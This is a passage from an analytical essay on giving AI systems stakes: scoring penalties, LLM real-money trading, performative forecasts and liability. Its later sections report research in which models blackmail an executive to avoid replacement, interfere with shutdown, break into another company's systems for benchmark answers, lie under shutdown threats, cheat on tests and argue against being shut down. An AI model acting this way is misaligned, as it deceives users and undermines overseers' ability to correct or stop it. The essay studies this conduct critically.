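| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

The models could also guess more readily. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly when the prompt gave no scoring rule, and 46% when it said to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

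With thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four models did worse than they would have by never answering. At a threshold of 75%, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The models had become more cautious, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. It could also be a failure to apply the threshold, since a model that correctly estimates its chance of being right at 60% but answers anyway loses just as many points as one that overestimates its chance.

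### The effect of one extra line

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) using the same wording as Kalai and colleagues. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, on average.

| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
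| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained almost as often at any of the three thresholds, so the 91% alone does not show that they were responding carefully to the scoring rule. The line also had a large effect when there was no scoring rule.

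Some decisions were also inconsistent. If a model with a fixed level of confidence declines a question when the threshold is 50%, it should also decline it at 90%. Without the extra line, one model violated this on 40% of the questions, although the average was about 13%.

Moon tested whether the models' difficulty was not knowing how likely they were to be right, by showing them one of their own answers and telling them the probability that it was correct. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. When raising the threshold should have changed the decision in this way, it reduced the models' probability of giving the answer by only about 4 percentage points more than when it should have made no difference. For a model that followed the rule exactly, that gap would have been 100 points. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B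 and Phi-4, responded much more strongly to the stated probability, but a higher threshold still raised their abstention on real questions by only about 3 points.

Another option is to let a program, rather than the model, decide which answers to release. Moon's program estimated the chance that each answer was right from the model's own assessment and its past results, then released only the answers above a threshold. It released 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon built the estimates from one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set on more obscure subjects, the program did worse at 75% than a model that never answered. The program reliably adjusts to the penalty, but it needs feedback from questions similar to those it will be used on.

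### Does confidence affect the decision at all?

Despite these failures, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's confidence is related to whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options and measured each model's confidence in its choice. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, which let the model decline to answer.

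GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions the second time. For every 10 points more confident it had been on a question, its chance of declining fell by about 12 points. It behaved roughly as if it needed to be 77% sure to answer, although nobody had given it a threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in its activity between questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while it processed new questions. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without any alteration, 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

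This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but it doesn't settle whether the push acted on anything like a belief about being right. Kumaran and colleagues picked out the confident cases by comparing the probability Gemma gave its best answer with the probability it gave to declining, so the push may have acted partly on a tendency to decline.

They also told the models, without mentioning a penalty, to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. Moon points out that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

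Gemma barely responded to the original instructions. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of them, and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but a single ordinary prompt may not be enough to make it do so.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Models | Questions | Effect of a higher penalty or threshold |
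|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 frontier models | Math, medicine, science | Almost none |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 models, several of them frontier | Math, science, expert questions | Almost none |
| Kalai and colleagues | 4 frontier models | Obscure facts | More abstention, but too little |
| Moon | Mainly small open models | Trivia and other facts | None, or slightly less abstention |

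Model size could explain why Moon's results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, since both used the same wording on short factual questions. It can't explain the results of the first two tests, because those tests included large models.

Whether a model responds to a stated penalty may depend on the type of question. Uncertainty about an obscure date may be fairly easy to detect because the model has nothing to work out, but a model that has just written a page of math may have little sign that the result is wrong. The usual training rewards for problems with checkable answers also encourage guessing. The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested on factual questions responded to thresholds too, which fits this explanation. But the tests differed in many other ways, so the explanation remains a guess until somebody runs the same models and prompts on both kinds of question.

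The wording also differed. Kalai and colleagues gave the models the cutoff and told them that abstaining earns points, whereas a model told only that errors lose 100 points has to work out that it should be 99% sure before answering. This may not matter much for the strongest models, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check that stated penalties instead of cutoffs. For small models, Moon found that wording mattered more than the threshold. Three ways of stating the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%, and a sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55%.

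Mohamadi and colleagues argue that prompt format alone can't explain a failure across so many models and penalties. The Gemma result makes this less certain, because paraphrasing the prompt turned an almost unresponsive model into a responsive one.

The stated penalty seems to have been a weak incentive for the models Kalai and colleagues tested and hardly an incentive at all for Moon's, since neither group did much to avoid it. It may be more accurate to call the penalty an instruction, because the points don't exist outside the conversation and mentioning them mainly tells the model what the user would prefer. None of the four tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which developers may have trained to follow such instructions better.

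### Threats and tips

Some users offer a model a tip for a good answer or threaten it with harm for a bad one. Meincke and colleagues tested both tactics on difficult multiple-choice questions in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025). Threats and tips generally had no significant effect on overall accuracy. They changed how well models answered some individual questions, but it was hard to predict whether a given prompt would help or hurt.

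That result concerns accuracy, and a tip could in principle make a model state its confidence more carefully without improving its answers. But since tips had no overall effect, these models were probably not holding back effort that a promise of money could bring out, the way \$130 did for the students in Nairobi.

### Six models with \$10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models \$10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, starting January 12, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices, its balance, its recent results and a summary of what had been winning and losing. It could search the web, keep notes and place trades, but it couldn't put more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9, the models could also trade real money on Polymarket.

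| Model | Return on Kalshi | Share of settled Kalshi bets won | Return on Polymarket | Trades on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20, test version | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0% | 0 |

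The average loss was 24.0% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. This doesn't mean that the models forecast better on Polymarket. They traded there for only half as long and made 481 trades, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi, and the only one that avoided a loss did so by never trading. (Zhang and colleagues put the average Kalshi loss over the same four weeks at 22.6%. That is hard to square with their other figures, because the accounts were already down 13.8% on February 14.)

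The models don't seem to have learned much from their losses, even though each one kept reading about its own mistakes. The average account lost about 0.41% of its starting value per day in the first 34 days and about 0.44% per day in the last 23. The markets may have become harder, so this doesn't prove that the feedback was useless.

Zhang and colleagues say the setup creates natural selection, because accurate models profit and inaccurate ones lose money. But any selection was very weak, since nobody removed or retrained the losing models and even the worst account kept more than two-thirds of its money.

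### What the trading losses leave open

A well-calibrated trader can lose money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents to buy but sells for only 48. A model whose forecasts exactly match the market's still loses 4% each time it buys and sells. If it does this with its whole account ten times, it loses about a third of its money. Gaps of 2 to 5 cents between buying and selling prices are common in these markets, and the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known.

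The share of bets won doesn't measure calibration either. Someone who pays 20 cents per contract makes money if 30% of their bets win, while someone who pays 95 cents loses money even if 90% win. GLM-4.7 had the smallest loss on Kalshi even though it won less than a third of its settled bets. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring calibration to future work. Their Kalshi results are also mostly about weather, which accounted for 71 to 97% of each model's settled bets.

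The study can't show whether risking real money made a difference, because it had no matching group that traded with simulated money. Four newer models did trade with simulated money, but only for three days. They also had an advantage because their orders always went through, while real orders often failed when nobody wanted to take the other side.

A matching group trading without real money might not have behaved differently. Two copies of a model given the same prices, balances and instructions should trade alike, apart from random variation, whether or not the money is real. Real money could matter only through its side effects, such as failed orders, or because the prompt mentions it. An experimenter could test the effect of the prompt by running many copies of one model on the same markets and stating in only half of the prompts that the money is real.

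People also lose money on these markets. One analysis found that more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterm elections lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

Later trading records don't look much better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two large groups of AI agents. In February and March, 3,505 user-funded accounts, all run by the same Qwen model, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. From June to August, a second group traded at live prices, mostly with simulated accounts of \$10,000. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money. The two groups traded in different markets, so they aren't a controlled comparison of real and simulated money.

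Trading results depend on both the quality of a model's probabilities and the quality of its betting. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tests only the trading decisions by holding the forecasts fixed and replaying recorded markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes KalshiBench, which scored frontier models' forecasts without any trading, using questions resolved after their training data ended. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made their calibration worse. The survey also reports that in Alpha Arena, a trading contest for language models, stated confidence didn't track performance. Since a trading agent's confidence often determines how much it bets, an overconfident agent is likely to bet too much as well as too often.

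## Is it safe to give an AI something to lose?

Giving AI systems something to lose might be unwise even if it made them better judges. Misleading people may be the easiest way for a system with something to lose to avoid losing it.

### A judge with an interest in the verdict

A judge shouldn't hear a case against a company whose shares she owns. Defenders of stakes can reply that they want the judge to have a stake in being accurate, not in who wins. Paying her by Brier score rewards accuracy without favoring either side, because a well-founded "no" earns as much as an equally well-founded "yes".

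The two kinds of stake are harder to separate if the judge's own survival depends on its work. Suppose a company asks an AI forecaster how likely a rival system is to do better, and will switch to the rival if the answer is 50% or more. The forecaster believes the probability is 60%. If it says 49%, its expected Brier score gets worse by $(0.60-0.49)^2$, or about 0.012. If it values staying in use more than that, it has an incentive to lie. The company could increase the penalty for inaccuracy, but the forecaster would also have an interest in the answers to questions about budgets, audits and safety tests, and nobody could list every such question in advance.

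The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor with no stake in any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Scientists could use it for research. It could also serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Bengio, compares it to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no stake in whether it rains.

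Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. Ordinary language models learn to imitate text by people who flatter, scheme and want to stay alive. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record most text as claims somebody made. "The bank is safe" would become "the bank's director said the bank is safe", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the director was right. Developers also couldn't use the effects of a prediction to reward, rank or select the predictor. They could still give it feedback by adding the actual outcomes to its training data for a later round.

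One objection is that training might produce hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer with a theorem about all the possible predictors that fit the data about equally well. The chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most the share of these predictors that are dangerous, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to 1,000 times as common, the chance is at most one in a million. The researchers expect both numbers to be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward. But they haven't measured either number, and they don't yet have a finished method for turning text into claims. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would fail in the same ways as AI agents.

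In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) criticize the guardrail too. They prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that external filters can't catch every harmful request or answer. They also ask why anyone would use an untrusted AI if a trustworthy guardrail were just as capable. One answer is that people want an AI that can carry out tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will favor autonomous agents, and Bengio concedes in the interview that the world is demanding systems with goals.

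Even a predictor that has no goals can affect the world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult a predictor to act on its answers, so those answers help cause what happens.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that states this assumption. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the forecast does affect the event.

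Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and some readers respond by withdrawing their money. For simplicity, assume the chance of a run is 30% plus half the published forecast.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast is 60%, because no other number is still correct after publication. But the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement is false, but it raises the chance of a run from 60% to 80%. This makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

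Oesterheld and colleagues give a more complicated bank example in which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all honest, because each would be accurate if the newspaper published it. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score does not favor the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. By their formula, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which would make a run about 95% likely.

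They prove that when forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. The gap between that forecast and the actual chance depends on how much the forecast influences the event. If the actual chance changes linearly with the forecast, as in the table, the gap under the Brier score is at most half the slope. The slope in the table is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. If each extra point in the forecast raised the chance of a run by only a hundredth of a point, the gap could be at most half a point. The problem is therefore negligible for forecasts of rainfall but could be serious for forecasts of bank runs.

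Better scoring rules can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only with very uneven rewards. A human forecaster might get millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

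Another remedy is for the forecaster to publish the last observed chance each time, without considering how the new forecast will change it. In the simple example, a forecaster who starts at 0% finds that the chance is 30% and publishes that. The chance then rises to 45%, so she publishes 45%, then 52.5%, and her forecasts approach the honest 60%. If there are several honest forecasts, the starting point determines which one she reaches.

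A third option is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. That removes the incentive to steer events, but depositors want to know what will happen now that everyone has heard it. Conditional forecasts might be more useful, such as the chance of a run if the central bank lends the bank money and the chance if it doesn't.

A model has no incentive to influence outcomes when a developer trains it on questions that were settled before it made its forecasts. The incentive appears when the developer rewards the model for forecasts that people are acting on. Giving the model real money to bet could strengthen that incentive, since a trader who has bet on a bank run profits from starting one.

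### What competition selects for

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks AI systems may learn to protect themselves even if nobody intends it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies will keep and copy the agents that bring the best results, and that these will tend to be deceptive and hard to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will often earn more. An agent that stays switched on also has more chances to achieve its goals.

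If Hendrycks is right, a market that ruins unsuccessful AI agents would be a dangerous version of the filter that Taleb and Sandis recommend for people, because accuracy would be only one way to survive. A defender of selection can reply that a developer could choose a narrower test, such as keeping whichever model has the best Brier score on questions that are already settled. Persuading people or resisting shutdown wouldn't improve that score. Hendrycks worries that competition will leave developers little freedom to choose such a test.

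Penalties can also select for cheating that goes undetected. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of training in which a monitor catches only some cheating. Penalizing the cheating it catches leaves the rest rewarded, so training can favor the kinds that the monitor tends to miss. Removing the reward for all cheating doesn't have this effect.

Evidence from real training is more encouraging. Hochberg reanalyzed published results for coding models that other researchers had trained with and without penalties for signs of deception. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced models whose code passed the visible tests much more often than the full set, which included hidden tests. With the largest penalty, 13 of 90 did. The penalties seem to have reduced the misbehavior, but these results don't show whether what remained was harder to detect.

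### Threats of loss and shutdown

Experimenters have also threatened models directly. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues put language models under pressure in a simulated trading job, and the models deceived their users. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes several later tests. In one, a simulated company planned to replace its AI system, and several models tried to blackmail an executive when they had no other way to achieve their assigned goal. In another, models solving math problems were warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

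The fall from 79 to 7 suggests that o3 was often just trying to finish its work, but seven refusals in 100 would still be far too many for a system that people need to be able to stop.

In an account of its blackmail experiments reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for answers to a benchmark. They were trying to get a high score rather than to survive, so an incentive can be dangerous even without a threat.

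*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a guessing game to test how a threat affects a model's honesty. A model secretly chose an object from a short list and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then made several copies of the conversation and asked each copy about a different object. An honest model would say "yes" in exactly one copy. The table shows how often each model said "no" in every copy.

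| Model | No threat | Told what counts as losing | Told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

In this game, models lost by telling the truth, but a penalty for lying can encourage honesty instead. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI sellers competed in a simulated market and often made false claims about their goods. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals did little to stop them. In one version of the test, sellers with no instruction to be honest made false claims 82% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. A warning that lying would damage their reputation reduced the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two other models still made false claims 81% and 72% of the time.

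A stake can make a model more honest if lying triggers the loss. A fine or a bad review can be tied to lying, but whether a model keeps operating depends on many things besides honesty.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested newer models on 20 small coding tasks. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Across 120 attempts each, two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Among the three that cheated, telling them they had failed repeatedly and been criticized raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. Ozer and Nti hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

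They also gave seven models written dilemmas that offered a shortcut. When the models responded as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When prompted to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700, and nearly all of those answers came from DeepSeek and Qwen. With that prompt, DeepSeek chose the shortcut 25% of the time without pressure and 65% of the time under a threat of shutdown. GPT-5.6 never chose it in 200 dilemmas but cheated on most of the coding tasks, so a model's answers to written dilemmas are a poor guide to how it will act.

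These models had only read about a threat, and they may have treated it as a hint about how to behave. Ozer and Nti found evidence of this when they asked models to choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. In a fresh conversation, a sentence about pressure made the models discount later payments 2.8 times as steeply. When the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers, they discounted 12.6 times as steeply, perhaps because they took the repeated questions as a request for different answers.

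Training can create a more lasting attachment. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on examples that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving. The models then argued against being shut down, saying that they had unfinished work and that their knowledge of their users would be lost. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued openly but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. That is much less alarming than blackmail, but an operator would still have to discount the model's advice about when to replace it.

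### Could a machine be hurt?

If a machine can lose something it cares about, the loss might hurt it. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that a system can suffer only if it meets at least four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be able to represent its own condition as bad, and be unable to recognize that this is only a representation.

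Metzinger thinks the risk of artificial suffering can't be calculated yet, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering. It could be enormous, since conscious machines might one day outnumber all the people who have ever lived. He also warns that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive if it helps AI systems learn faster. Man and Damasio's proposal for vulnerable robots shows how a search for better learning could lead towards such suffering.

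*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. A narrower reply is that losing points or money in a trading account doesn't make a program conscious. That seems right, but it doesn't help those who think judgment requires real stakes. They can credit a program's good calibration to its stakes only if it minds its losses, and in that case they have to justify making it suffer.

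They could avoid this dilemma if a machine could have the useful effects of pain without the suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) casts doubt on this possibility. Metzinger is more open to it, suggesting that a machine might represent its frustrated preferences without identifying with them. But this could take extra computation, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to skip it.

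### Rewarding honest reports separately

A developer can encourage honesty without threatening the model. In work OpenAI published in December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a confession after each main answer, and rewarded the honesty of the confession separately from the success of the answer.

Suppose a model cheats to pass a coding test and earns 1 point. If the developer takes the point back when the model admits this, it loses a point for being honest. If the developer lets the model keep the point and gives it another for an honest confession, it scores higher by admitting what it did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's confession method rarely missed misbehavior.

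A confession lets the developer repair the test, which removes the reward for cheating in future training, although the cheating already confessed still earns its point. If the developer used confessions to punish the model, training would again encourage the model to hide what it had done. Rewarding only the confession wouldn't work either, because the model could fail on purpose and honestly admit it, much as in confidence reward hacking.

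Training models to admit minor faults can make them more honest about serious ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to confess to hidden harmful objectives when questioned, even under pressure to conceal them.

*Split Personality Training* points out that both methods change the parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could make it worse at that work. It proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters that are active only when the model writes its report. None of these methods can make a model report a mistake it hasn't detected, so it still needs calibration for those mistakes.

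Developers can also reward a model for reporting that a task can't be done. Hochberg reports that, since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has been expanding its automatic graders to do this. The agents in that test rarely gave up, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. The reward has to be larger than the expected reward from cheating. But a large reward also encourages the model to call hard tasks impossible, so developers need to check some of its reports.

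A clear instruction is sometimes enough to stop models from cheating. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their coding tasks, telling the models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts with that instruction. It worked partly because it described the exact problem the models would face, which a developer can't always do in advance.

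### Making developers bear the loss

Taleb and Sandis want people who might harm others to share in the damage. An AI system's developer and the company that deploys it profit from the system, and legal liability would make them bear the losses from its bad advice. They already have money and reputations to lose, and unlike a model with fixed parameters, they can respond to a loss by retraining the model or withdrawing it from use.

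Suppose a right answer is worth \$1 to a user and a wrong one does \$9 of damage. The model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If the developer earns 10 cents per answer, right or wrong, it makes the most money when the model answers everything. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it has a reason to train the model to decline when it is unsure.

However, the developer would now want the model to answer only when it was about 99% sure, because the developer would pay for all the damage but collect only a tenth of the benefit. If the developer still paid for the damage but earned the full \$1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, its threshold would match the user's 90%. Liability can therefore make a developer more careful but also too cautious.

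Liability also works poorly for disasters. A company worth \$1 billion can't pay for \$100 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to care about the other \$99 billion. It is much like the fund manager who shares in the profits but not in the eventual crash. Requiring insurance might help, but an insurer would have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

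A company might also avoid looking for problems that it would have to pay for. Hochberg notes that AI companies hold nearly all the relevant evidence and decide how much of it to disclose. Hochberg proposes that they report incidents, near misses and attempted fixes to an independent body. This would probably require new regulation or broader powers for existing regulators. The body could also collect models' stated probabilities and check them against what happened, so that a company couldn't hide poor calibration by withholding the record.
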